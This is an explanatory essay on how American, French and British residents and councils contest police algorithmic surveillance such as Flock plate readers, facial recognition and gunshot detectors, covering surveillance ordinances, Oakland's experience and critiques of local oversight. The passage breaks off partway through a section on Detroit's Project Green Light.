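# Local resistance to algorithmic surveillance as evidence on democratic oversight of AI

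## What the systems do and who decides on them

Algorithmic surveillance is the use of software to pick out people, vehicles or events from the output of cameras and microphones, usually for the police. Four kinds are common in cities. Plate readers record the number plates of passing vehicles, facial recognition compares faces with stored photographs, video analytics flags or searches footage by its content, and gunshot detectors pick up the sound of gunfire. Since the mid-2010s, residents of American, French and British cities have contested all four at council meetings, in court and, more recently, at the ballot box.

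There are now hundreds of these disputes, and their outcomes vary widely. The best counts are of disputes over Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose license plate readers serve more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), a republished NPR report. In February 2026, that report counted at least 30 places that had dropped or switched off their Flock cameras since the start of 2025. By late August, the *Flock Termination Tracker*, maintained by the Oakland anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, counted 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Other cities heard the same objections and kept their cameras, and Flock said in February that it was gaining far more agencies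 than it was losing.

A majority of San Diego's council voted in mid-2026 to continue the city's Flock contract, but five months later, on 16 November, the council voted unanimously to end it, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a public radio story republished by PANA, a local community group. Denver's council unanimously refused an extension in May 2025, but the cameras stayed on. The vendor was the same and the product much the same in each place, so the different outcomes must have other causes. That makes the cases useful evidence on whether the public can control an AI system that a government agency wants to use. Some people conclude that local government can do it, while others think local oversight changes little. Police and their supporters respond that the tools solve crimes and that removing them has drawbacks.

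### From signal to police action

A plate reader's camera, mounted on a pole, a trailer or a police car, photographs each passing vehicle. Software converts the plate in the image to text, which the system stores with the time and place. The software then compares the text with a "hot list" of wanted or stolen vehicles, and a match produces an alert on the officer's in-car computer. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes what follows an alert in Los Angeles, where the cameras made about 210 million readings in August and September 2025. The alert does not immediately give the reason for the listing, so the officer has to look it up. Department policy also requires officers to try to verify the record before any stop. Depending on the record, the stop may be ordinary or "high-risk",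 in which case officers call for backup and air support, draw their weapons and order the occupants out.

Errors enter this chain at two points. The software can misread a letter, a digit or the state of registration. It can also read the plate correctly but match it to a stale record that nobody removed after the owner got the car back. Better cameras reduce only the first kind of error. Entries in California's state database stay until the agency that made them removes them, while the Los Angeles police department's own manual entries expire after three days.

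Most readings match nothing on the hot list, but they remain in the database. Los Angeles keeps them for five years. Investigators can look up where a car has been, and Flock's software also lets them search by make, model and colour. Flock links its customers' records in a national network, so an officer can trace a car far outside the officer's own city. Much of the dispute over plate readers is about this archive and who searches it, more than about the roadside alerts.

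Facial recognition uses a string of numbers, called a template, where a plate reader uses the plate. Software locates a face in an image and computes the template from it, designed so that two pictures of one person usually give similar numbers. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that campaigns against these systems, describes the template as a signature built from distances between facial features. In most current systems, a neural network has learned from large sets of photographs which numbers to compute, and they need not correspond to anything a person could name. The software compares two templates and produces a similarity score, which is not the probability that the faces belong to the same person. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system reports a match. A higher threshold flags fewer strangers but misses more of the people the police want.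 Setting it is a policy choice as well as a technical one, because it affects how many innocent people the police will approach for each wanted person they find.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images the police have loaded. When the system finds a possible match, an officer compares the two pictures before deciding whether to stop the person. A longer watchlist makes false alerts more likely. If someone who is not on the list has a one in ten million chance of wrongly matching any single entry, a list of 1,000 entries raises the chance of a false alert to roughly one in 10,000.

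Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for faces that match one in an existing image, often a frame of security footage. French police can use it to search the photographs of some 8 million people in the national criminal records file. Such a search commonly returns a list of the most similar faces, ranked by similarity. Unless the system sets a minimum similarity score, the list will contain candidates even when the right person is not in the database, so the outcome depends heavily on the investigator's judgment.

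Video analytics can work without identifying anyone. One algorithm isolates shapes in the picture, a second labels them (person, car, suitcase) and records attributes such as the colour of clothing, and a third follows each shape from frame to frame. The buyer can set the system to raise an alarm when a person crosses a line, lies on the ground or stays too long in one spot. The alarm goes to an operator in a control room, who decides whether to send a patrol. The labels also make footage searchable after the event. La Quadrature du Net gives the example of finding every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers in one area over the past 24 hours. The systems appeal to cities because they reduce the labour of watching video. Marseille stated in contract documents in 2018 that its operators could not watch all of its video feeds.

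Approving such a system for one use can make another available through a change of settings, a problem that is less acute with plate readers. Software that can detect an object lying in the road can also detect a person sleeping on the pavement, and La Quadrature du Net argues that no technical boundary separates the two uses. The group also reports that BriefCam, a package said to be in use in as many as 200 French towns, has a facial recognition checkbox that is ticked by default. These are an opponent's accounts, based partly on field reports, but the underlying point that the same algorithms can serve different uses is sound.

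Gunshot detectors use networks of microphones on roofs and poles. When several microphones pick up a sudden loud noise, software classifies it as a probable gunshot or as something else, such as a firework or a backfiring engine. The software locates the source by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so a microphone that registers the bang one second after another is about 343 metres farther from the source. Each pair of microphones narrows the source to a curve on the map, and the curves from three or more microphones cross near it. With ShotSpotter, the best-known of these systems, the company's staff review the recording before the alert goes to police dispatchers, who send a car. If the officers find no casings or witnesses, they often cannot tell a false alert from a real shot that left no trace. The uses of these detectors can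 also spread beyond gunshots. Techdirt, a technology policy site, notes that Flock markets its own microphones as detectors of "community disruption", a category that includes fireworks and street gatherings for stunt driving.

### Two ways to count false alerts

A vendor and a critic can give very different error rates for the same system and both be correct, because one can divide false alerts by the number of people scanned and the other by the total number of alerts. Suppose a live facial recognition camera scans one million passers-by, of whom 100 are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 100 and raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 of the others. It therefore produces 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones from the 999,900 people not on the list.

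The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by everything scanned, which in this example is 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The false alert share is the number of false alerts divided by all alerts, which is 100 out of 190, or about 53%. An officer answering an alert is therefore slightly more likely than not to be facing the wrong person, even though the system makes a false alert for only one passer-by in 10,000.

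In general, let *p* be the fraction of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *d* the fraction of those whom the system detects, and *f* the fraction of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Then:

false alert share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The share therefore depends heavily on how many wanted people actually walk past, which is a fact about the street and the watchlist and has nothing to do with the quality of the software. Keeping *d* at 90% and *f* at one in 10,000 gives these results:

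| Watchlisted people among one million passers-by | True alerts | False alerts | False alert rate | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 0.01% | about 92% |
| 100 | 90 | about 100 | 0.01% | about 53% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 100 | 0.01% | about 10% |

The share from one deployment is therefore a poor guide to the share in a place with a different crowd or watchlist. Neither measure counts misses, such as the ten watchlisted people in the original example who walked by without an alert. The false alert rate has little meaning for gunshot detectors, because their microphones run continuously and there is no natural count of things scanned, so auditors use the share. False alerts are harder to define for plate readers, because the software can read a plate correctly but match it to an outdated record, which is still a false alert for the driver whom the police pull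 over.

### Who can say no

Police commanders are usually the first people who can refuse a system, and sometimes they do. In July 2026, the Los Angeles police department announced that it would not renew its agreement with Flock, because of its data ownership terms. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) adds that the two sides kept negotiating. That month, the city's Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, voted to require public input and its own approval for any new plate reader contract.

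City councils control budgets and large contracts. Some also have a surveillance ordinance, a law requiring public reports and a council vote before an agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. These votes can cover many decisions at once. City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026) includes a resolution by which the California city's council would approve use policies for drones and community video streams, accept revised policies for fixed cameras, and let the city manager add drones to an existing Flock contract. Before such a vote, councils often get nonbinding advice from an appointed body. For this one, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) included a letter about Flock as a vendor and the combined effect of the separate systems.

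Mayors can block a council or go around it. Bowen (2026) reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* that a San Diego council committee voted in October 2026 to end the Flock contract, but the decision still needed the full council's approval and could be vetoed. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had supported the cameras, announced three days before the final vote that he would not veto the decision. After Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension, the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them.

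Voters have begun to decide on these systems directly. On 3 November 2026, League City, a suburb of Houston, asked residents whether the police should continue to use plate readers at fixed locations, and they voted no by 25,436 to 21,673 in unofficial returns. The vote was advisory, but the council had already resolved to follow it and to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a "no", according to *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026). Voters in York, Maine, went further, passing a measure that residents had put on the ballot by petition. It removes the town's plate readers and requires a popular vote before any future surveillance installation.

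France and the United Kingdom have national data protection regulators, which can investigate a police system and order changes without asking any council. The United States has no general equivalent and relies more on courts. The American Civil Liberties Union's San Diego foundation, for example, sued the city and its police over the Flock cameras in September 2026. State and national governments can also overrule the authorities below them. In late August 2026 the governor of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida's transport department banned plate readers from state highways. Such governments can also act in the technology's favour. French towns had been using video analytics for years without a clear legal basis when parliament authorised trials of it in a 2023 law for the Paris Olympics.

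### How purchases escape a vote

A council can generally refuse an acquisition when an agency spends more than a set amount or buys something that the law classes as surveillance technology. The council may never review an acquisition that is free, costs slightly less than that amount or falls under an exemption.

San Diego's ordinance is among the stricter ones, but it left a gap of this sort. In December 2025 the city's police signed up for Flock Nova, a platform that combines a department's camera footage, dispatch calls, police records and other data. The first year was a free trial, after which the platform would cost $230,000 a year. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the contract the following April, and the city's privacy board, made up of appointed residents who review surveillance proposals, learned of it from the reporter. Police said they had never activated Nova and argued that it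 was exempt because it only analyses data from technology the city had already approved. The board could not dispute the exemption because it has no say over what counts as surveillance technology. In Palm Springs the same product went to the council, which approved the agreement but asked for clearer wording on the city's privacy policies, The Palm Springs Post reported.

Police departments also acquire systems through gifts, loans and grants. The Los Angeles inspector general traced the funding of the 298 pole-mounted plate readers whose data the city's police department can use. The department bought 60 with a federal homeland security grant, two council districts paid for 139, and the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity, supplied 49 with money from homeowners' associations. Flock lent the other 50 for free after the Palisades fire of January 2025. The loan agreement was for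 six months and lacks the city attorney's signature. The cameras were still on loan in July 2026. The donated cameras passed one public check, approval by the police commission, whose members are appointed rather than elected.

Equipment that is free at first tends to cost money later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, cites Sumner, Washington, where a $50,000 grant covered the whole first year of a Flock system, after which the city faced fees of about $39,000 a year. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter but kept using it when the company provided it for free. By the time a bill arrives, officers rely on the system, and a council that might have declined to buy it has to decide whether to remove it.

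Contracts can also fall just below the amount that requires a council vote. Lookout News found that Denver's mayor had extended the Flock contract with a cap of $498,500, while the council must approve contracts of $500,000 or more. In Arizona, according to the same outlet, police departments covered the cost from their own budgets, or the contract went onto a consent agenda, a list of items that a council passes together without debate. Sometimes a vote takes place but few people know what it is about. Drop Site News' *Millions in Public Funds, Zero Public Input* reports that the board of Scarsdale, New York, discussed its Flock system under the heading "public safety equipment".

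Some of this happens for ordinary reasons rather than to evade oversight. Spending thresholds spare councils from voting on every small purchase, and it is prudent to try a system before buying it. Those reasons are less convincing for a contract $1,500 under the limit in a city whose council unanimously opposed a larger one.

### What counts as success

Residents who challenge a system can succeed by ending its use, placing real limits on it, or making the agency or vendor disclose how it works and how officers use it. In Flagstaff, Arizona, police cut the storage period for licence plate readings from 30 days to 14 and restricted sharing to two local agencies before the council ended the contract. Moirans, a small town in south-eastern France, refused to release the user manual for its BriefCam software, citing trade secrecy. La Quadrature du Net won a favourable opinion from the national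 commission on access to documents, then sued, and the town handed over the manual before the court could rule.

A challenge succeeds in this sense if it had an effect, whether or not the outcome was wise. A council that listens to its residents and keeps the cameras for stated reasons has also exercised control. League City's mayor told the council before the referendum that the cameras "definitely work" and also raise privacy concerns, and about 46% of voters wanted to keep them.

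It is harder to establish that a success lasted than that it happened. Secure Justice counts terminations, suspensions and refusals to renew together, and dates each one by the vote or announcement rather than the day the cameras were switched off. A suspension can lapse, and another vendor can take over the poles. San Diego agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, and public pressure ended that programme, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a copy of a San Diego Union-Tribune story. In 2023 the council approved Flock's plate readers. In November 2026 it voted to remove both those and the city's current "Smart Streetlights", the second time San Diego had stopped cameras in its streetlights (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

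## The case for local control

A police department can avoid a council vote by accepting cameras as a gift or by keeping a contract just under the spending limit. Supporters of local control believe cities can close these gaps with a surveillance ordinance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a national civil rights organisation, has promoted these laws since 2016. Its campaign began with 17 partner organisations and legislation in 11 cities, according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. The partners ranged from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, which opposes federal power.

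The campaign objects to leaving the choice of surveillance tools to agency executives, who EFF says decide in secret after hearing only from sales agents. Federal money makes this easier. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment since 2001, usually without public debate. The ACLU also reported that police used surveillance disproportionately in communities of colour and low-income areas in the few cities where police data was public, including Baltimore and Oakland.

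Advocates of local control conclude that the people who live with a system should decide on it through their elected council, and that the council must be free to refuse it. EFF thinks refusal will often be the best answer. Under the campaign's principles, set out in the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* (2017), councils should approve specific technologies for specific uses, and any other use should be unlawful.

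### How a surveillance ordinance works

Oakland, California, passed its surveillance ordinance in May 2018, and EFF recommends several of its clauses to other cities. Under the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), city staff first list every surveillance technology the city has or uses. The Privacy Advisory Commission ranks the items by their potential effect on civil liberties, and staff then submit documents for at least one item a month, starting with the highest ranked. This reveals systems that the police acquired before the law existed, which they can keep using until the council votes. The ACLU's model bill, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), is stricter and requires an agency to stop using an existing system if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the paperwork.

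Staff write an impact report for each technology. It explains how the product works, where the city may deploy it, what it costs and whether the vendor will hold the data. It must also list the alternatives that staff rejected, with their reasons, and describe other governments' experience with the product, including failures and abuses. Council members can then compare the vendor's claims with results elsewhere before they commit any money.

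A second document, the use policy, states who may search the data and for what purposes, how long the city keeps it and which outside agencies can see it. Police departments often have such policies already, but the ordinance makes them legally enforceable, so a judge can hold a department to its promise to delete readings after six months.

The commission reviews both documents and advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, staff can go to the council without it. This step is meant to give council members an informed source other than the police and the vendor. Boards differ in their independence. Oakland's members are volunteer residents, while San Francisco gave the job to a 15-member committee that includes 13 department heads. EFF notes that they may hesitate to turn down another city agency.

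The council then decides at a public meeting. The ACLU's bill requires the city to publish the documents at least 21 days before the hearing, so that residents have time to read them, find experts and organise. Davis, California, allows 30 days. Oakland's council can approve a technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no alternative with a lower cost or a smaller effect on rights would be as effective. EFF values this test because a council could otherwise approve proposals without scrutiny. But the ordinance gives no method for weighing benefits against costs, so members need not show how they reached their conclusion.

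Every year staff must report how they used the technology, who received the data, what it cost, and any breaches or violations of the policy. They must also supply crime statistics or other information that helps residents judge whether the technology works. The council then weighs the costs and benefits again, and if it changes its mind, the city must stop using the system. Much of this is routine. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), the police agreed in April 2026 to add a statement about policy violations to one annual report, and a commission member moved to send the report to the council with a favourable recommendation.

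The last step is the right to sue. Anyone may ask a court to enforce Oakland's ordinance or a use policy without proving that the police watched them personally. This matters because people rarely know when a covert system has recorded them. Someone whose data the city unlawfully collected or shared can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, and the city pays a winning plaintiff's legal fees. The ACLU's bill goes further, with fines of up to $2,500 for knowing violations and a ban on using unlawfully collected data as evidence.

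These texts cover most of the ways purchases go through without a vote. Neither has a minimum price, and both cover donated equipment. The ACLU's bill also covers borrowed equipment and software that combines or analyses surveillance data, which would include the Flock Nova platform that San Diego's police considered exempt. Oakland allows unapproved technology in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or at an event with at least 10,000 people, but staff must normally return it within seven days.

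A council can refuse a contract without an ordinance. EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) credits that year's Flock cancellations to officials who had begun to treat these purchases as political decisions. An ordinance makes it more likely that the decision reaches the council and that members have documents to read when it does.

### Why approval should come before use

Many governments instead let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision. Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In experiments, people defer to automated advice even after being trained and explicitly told to check it. When they override an algorithm, they tend to make the results worse. Explaining the algorithm's output does not solve the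 problem and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

Green thinks better training can reduce these problems but not remove them, because judging an algorithm's predictions is so difficult. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

Another objection is that requiring a human to decide makes a poor system look safe and directs blame at the employee who used it. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen the system.

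Green proposes a two-stage approval process. An agency would first justify the algorithm in writing, and the public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be forbidden however accurate the software. For other uses, the agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, and that people make better decisions when using it. The agency would need to test the last point with experiments, ideally with lay volunteers first and then with the staff who will use the system. Green's model for cities is the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018.

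Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores in criminal courts. Applied to police cameras, the argument is stronger for face matches and outdated records than for misread plates. An officer can check a misread plate by looking at the car but cannot tell from the roadside that a stolen-car record is out of date, and comparing two photographs of a stranger is difficult. Green also asks for more than the ordinances require. Oakland's impact report must cover a product's track record elsewhere, but the city does not have to test whether its own officers would catch the product's mistakes.

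### Equipping residents to ask technical questions

A public hearing is less useful if nobody in the room understands the system. Seattle passed an early and strong ordinance in 2017, yet the staff who carried it out did not regard any of the city's surveillance technologies as algorithmic, even though several used machine learning to read text or recognise faces. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) report this finding from their earlier research in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* and offer tools in response.

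The toolkit has three parts. The first is a flowchart that helps a resident work out from public information whether a device contains an algorithm and what the algorithm does. A plate reader, for example, may look like an ordinary camera. Some models ignore the issuing state, so they can confuse an Arizona car with a Pennsylvania car that has a similar plate number. The second part is a list of questions for officials about the harm a system may do, both when it fails and when it works as intended. One draft question was whether operators learn how accurate the system is. The third part is an online demonstration that compares ten celebrity photographs with a database of 60 and shows the closest matches. Similarity scores were generally higher for people with darker skin. The demonstration can show a newcomer what bias looks like, though ten photographs are too few to measure it.

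The team first designed the toolkit for government employees. A civil rights organisation persuaded them to write it for community organisers instead, and the team focused on the public comment period before a council decision to meet the organisers' needs. Organisers also found the machine learning vocabulary overwhelming, so the team simplified it, which made the data scientists advising them uncomfortable. The team worried that demonstrating errors in facial recognition would suggest that an accurate system is harmless. They tested the toolkit's clarity with community panels, but did not test whether residents who used it got better answers from officials or changed a vote.

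### Oakland's record

Oakland has tried the whole procedure for longer than almost any other city. It began in 2013, when the city quietly planned to extend a federally funded surveillance network from its port and airport to its streets. The Domain Awareness Center would have combined plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition software and more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021). After residents and the ACLU of Northern California objected, the council confined the centre to the port and airport and set up a temporary citizens' committee to write its privacy policy. In January 2016 the council created the permanent, nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission.

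The commission started meeting that July and drafted the surveillance ordinance with city staff. Members discussed it at six monthly meetings and a public hearing before approving it unanimously, according to a City of Oakland staff report (2017). When the council passed it, Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California called it a landmark in protecting residents from secret police surveillance.

The early results support that view. At the commission's second meeting, a deputy police chief publicly explained for the first time how the department used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate phones. The department had used them since 2006. The commission wrote a policy that requires a warrant and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also investigated police assistance with a 2017 immigration raid and uncovered a little-known agreement with ICE, the federal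 immigration agency. The council later ended the agreement. In January 2021, the council widened the city's facial recognition ban to cover other remote biometric identification and software that predicts crime.

Plate readers were much harder to control. The department's 2016 policy required deletion after six months. Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, began asking for audits and other records in 2019, and the department told him to file a public records request. In February 2021 the commission advised the council to suspend the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to produce the documents. The records that arrived that August showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the readings, outside the limits in the policy. The police also acknowledged that they kept readings for two years and had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018.

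Hofer sued the city the next month as a private individual, together with Secure Justice, the group he directs. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) quoted the ordinance's commitment to "legally enforceable safeguards". Hofer chaired an official commission, but his position had not been enough to get the records, so he used a right to sue that every resident had.

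The commissioners were volunteers, most of whom worked in privacy or technology. They had no lawyer or investigator, and the chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, was the only city employee assigned to help them and had other duties. One commissioner told The Oaklandside that none of them had time to track down facts, and two had privately asked Hofer whether they should resign. DeVries blamed the trouble on misunderstandings and did not think the police were trying to thwart the commission.

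The council's later decisions were mixed. In October 2022 the police chief and Hofer agreed on new plate reader rules, according to the City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022). KALW's *Oakland City Council vote allows for continued use* (2022) reported that the council then voted to let the police keep using the readers. DeVries told the station that plate readers were harder to judge than other tools because about 99% of the drivers they record have done nothing wrong.

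Three years later the council rejected the commission's advice. The police wanted a $2.25 million Flock contract for a network of nearly 300 cameras. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against it because of data-sharing risks and doubts about the vendor (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). The plan stalled in a council committee in November, when Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown voted no. On 16 December the full council approved it 7–1, with Brown now in favour and Fife against (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). By then two commissioners had resigned in frustration, according to Hoodline (2025). The police had cited a 42% fall in vehicle theft during 2025, but that figure does not show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

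The commission's objections still seem to have affected the terms. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists amendments that ban sharing data with immigration authorities, require two approvals for any new data sharing and independent audits every quarter, and call for a new tender within 18 months. Protesters and a lawsuit had raised similar points, so the amendments cannot be attributed to the commission alone.

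The city had still not executed the contract by late August 2026, a local reporter said in Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026). Any safeguard that depended on the contract's terms was therefore not yet in force. The police were also seeking to search the plate data for more reasons, according to a resident's comment on the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology*, a committee item from July 2026. Only five members of the nine-seat commission voted at its June meeting, according to draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission's Agenda* (2026).

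### Do cities follow their own ordinances?

In November 2026, ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* counted 26 jurisdictions with such laws, covering nearly 18 million people. EFF had counted 18 about five years earlier. The population figure almost certainly includes New York City, which has more than eight million residents and a much weaker law. New Yorkers get 45 days to comment on a proposed police policy, but their council cannot veto the technology. Only about half of the 18 million people therefore live where elected officials can refuse a system under such a law.

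Evidence on compliance is limited and mixed. In 2021 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group, found significant gains in transparency and accountability in jurisdictions it called successful, which makes the finding partly circular. The group said it was too early to judge many of the laws, and it found minimal compliance by New York's police. The city's council has since passed a package to strengthen the law, according to Stateside Associates' *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance*. A review in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called local surveillance laws promising but warned that vendors still use nondisclosure agreements to shield their products. Oakland's ordinance and the ACLU's bill void any such agreements that conflict with them.

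San Francisco has been slow to carry out its broad surveillance law. The San Francisco Office of the Controller's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) found that 31 technologies already in use when the ordinance passed in 2019 still had no approved use plans. A wide definition of surveillance technology closes loopholes, but it also adds to this backlog. The auditors criticised the law for treating every technology it covers alike, whatever its effect on privacy, because staff may waste effort on low-risk uses.

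Critics say these ordinances rely too heavily on the police to follow rules and report their own violations. San Francisco tightened its rules on Flock data in October 2026, but similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches, according to *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (Sturm, 2026). In Oakland, Hofer and Secure Justice settled their first lawsuit in 2024 and sued again in November 2025. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports their allegations that the city broke the settlement "from the first day" its revised plate reader policy took effect, and that access logs show millions of searches by outside agencies. The police say they have blocked agencies outside California since they began using Flock, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council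 committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

Supporters can reply that the ordinance helped bring Oakland's earlier violations to light. The police disclosed the FBI's access and the missing audits in documents for a commission hearing, which a city without a commission might never have held. This is good evidence that the procedure exposes misconduct, but weaker evidence that it stops misconduct. EFF recommends stronger private lawsuits, with full legal fees and no clause that lets an agency escape a case by complying after a threat to sue. But lawsuits are slow, and Oakland's first took about three years to settle.

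Hofer wants full-time investigators with access to the data. In 2021, after advising other cities on the model, he told The Oaklandside, "I don't think it can work at all without an inspector general." Seattle had paid staff at the time, with 18 people in its privacy programme and three working full time on the ordinance, but its chief privacy officer still called the work "a slog".

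## The case that local oversight changes little

In calling for an inspector general, Hofer assumes that surveillance ordinances would work if cities enforced them properly. Some opponents of police surveillance think better enforcement would not help, because the procedure itself favours the police. They say that a hearing lets residents speak but seldom stops a purchase, and that the police can claim public consent afterwards.

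### Approval as a shield

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer group from Skid Row, a poor district of Los Angeles, states this view bluntly in *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020). It calls ordinances "surveillance bureaucracy" and argues that they presume residents will accept surveillance as long as the state follows a set procedure. People who want no surveillance then have to argue within a process for setting its terms. According to the group, the police write the reports and control the agenda, and new rules lead them to spend more on compliance, not to watch fewer people. The group thinks public hearings and council votes make matters worse, because they let the police say that the community controls the technology.

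The coalition, which supports outright bans, says it forced the ACLU and its partners to withdraw a proposed Los Angeles ordinance, and then helped defeat SB 1186, a bill that would have extended the model across California. It also credits organising and direct action with ending three Los Angeles police programmes in 2019 and 2020, including PredPol, software that forecast where crime would happen. This is the group's own account, and it does not separate the campaign's effect from any other reasons the department had for ending them.

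Vincent Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* (2023) offers firmer evidence. Southerland, a legal scholar who also wants the police to lose these tools, examines how ordinances had worked in Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. By September 2021, Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. Berkeley's civilian police commission had approved all four that came before it. The city justified one of them, GPS trackers, as effective against bicycle thieves but gave no figures. Councils could also ignore their advisers without giving a reason. When Seattle's advisory group asked the city to store license plate readings for 45 days instead of 90, the council kept the 90 days.

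Few residents took part in oversight. Seattle's paperwork for police plate readers ran to 353 pages, and an average of nine members of the public commented on each technology. The city's own review found that commenters were mainly white and did not live in the neighbourhoods where over-surveillance was a concern.

An approved policy can also turn an objection to surveillance into a question of whether the agency followed the policy. The ACLU of Washington complained that Seattle's transport department had used traffic cameras to monitor protests. The matter was settled when the city auditor found that the department had followed its approved report.

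This record does not prove that the reviews had no effect. Most of the tools were already in use, and councils find it harder to withdraw a tool than to refuse a new one. Police may also have dropped plans they expected to fail review, and Southerland concedes that nobody may ever know how often that happened.

### The legibility trap

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) tries to explain why public participation so often leaves a system unchanged. It argues that an institution can account only for what it has recorded, and that it chooses the categories, such as attendance, themes of feedback and compliance with a checklist, before anyone speaks. A request for shorter data storage fits those categories, but a demand not to deploy the system doesn't, so the institution leaves it out of the record or records it as something milder. The paper calls this the "legibility trap",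 after the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify society to administer it. Because officials can fall into the trap in good faith, Pandey and Saxena expect little from friendlier meetings or more detailed records.

They collected 22 documents on three cases: a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, facial recognition in Detroit, and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. The documents include contracts, policies, evaluations and laws, as well as some texts by community groups, included for comparison. The five coding categories were whether residents appear as speakers, what words describe their contribution, how the institution justifies its decision, where residents' views appear in the document, and what residents said elsewhere that the document omits. Both authors coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not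 publish how often they had agreed.

The child welfare case fits the theory well. Allegheny County's tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. A county information sheet cites six project meetings as evidence of community engagement. The people named as consulted in the county's evaluation included agency staff, service providers, foundations and a family court judge, but none of the families whose records the tool would score. In separate research, affected families objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena found no county document recording that officials considered this objection.

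Oakland did better, and the paper attributes this to four conditions. The law let the council refuse a technology, the advisory commission was independent of the police, the agency had to justify its request, and it had to report every year. But the police still withheld documents from the commission, so the paper calls Oakland only a partial escape.

The study relies on documents, which show how officials described a decision but not why they made it. It uses three cases chosen to illustrate different forms of the trap, so it cannot show how common the trap is.

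### Detroit's Project Green Light

Skeptics of local oversight cite Detroit as a place where residents took full part in a formal process and changed nothing. Under Project Green Light, which began in January 2016, businesses install cameras that send live video to a police monitoring centre, and in return they get priority when they call 911. Joining cost $4,000 to $6,000, according to Vice's *Detroit extends contract of facial recognition program that doesn't work*. *America Under Watch*, a 2019 report from Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology, found that more than 500 places had joined by April of that year, including churches, schools and addiction clinics.

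In July 2017 Detroit bought facial recognition software from DataWorks Plus for about $1.05 million. The software compared faces with 500,000 police mug shots. The specification required it to be able to scan at least 100 live video feeds, but city officials denied using it on live video, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network*. The police department had no written policy for the software until July 2018, and the agreements that businesses signed did not mention it.

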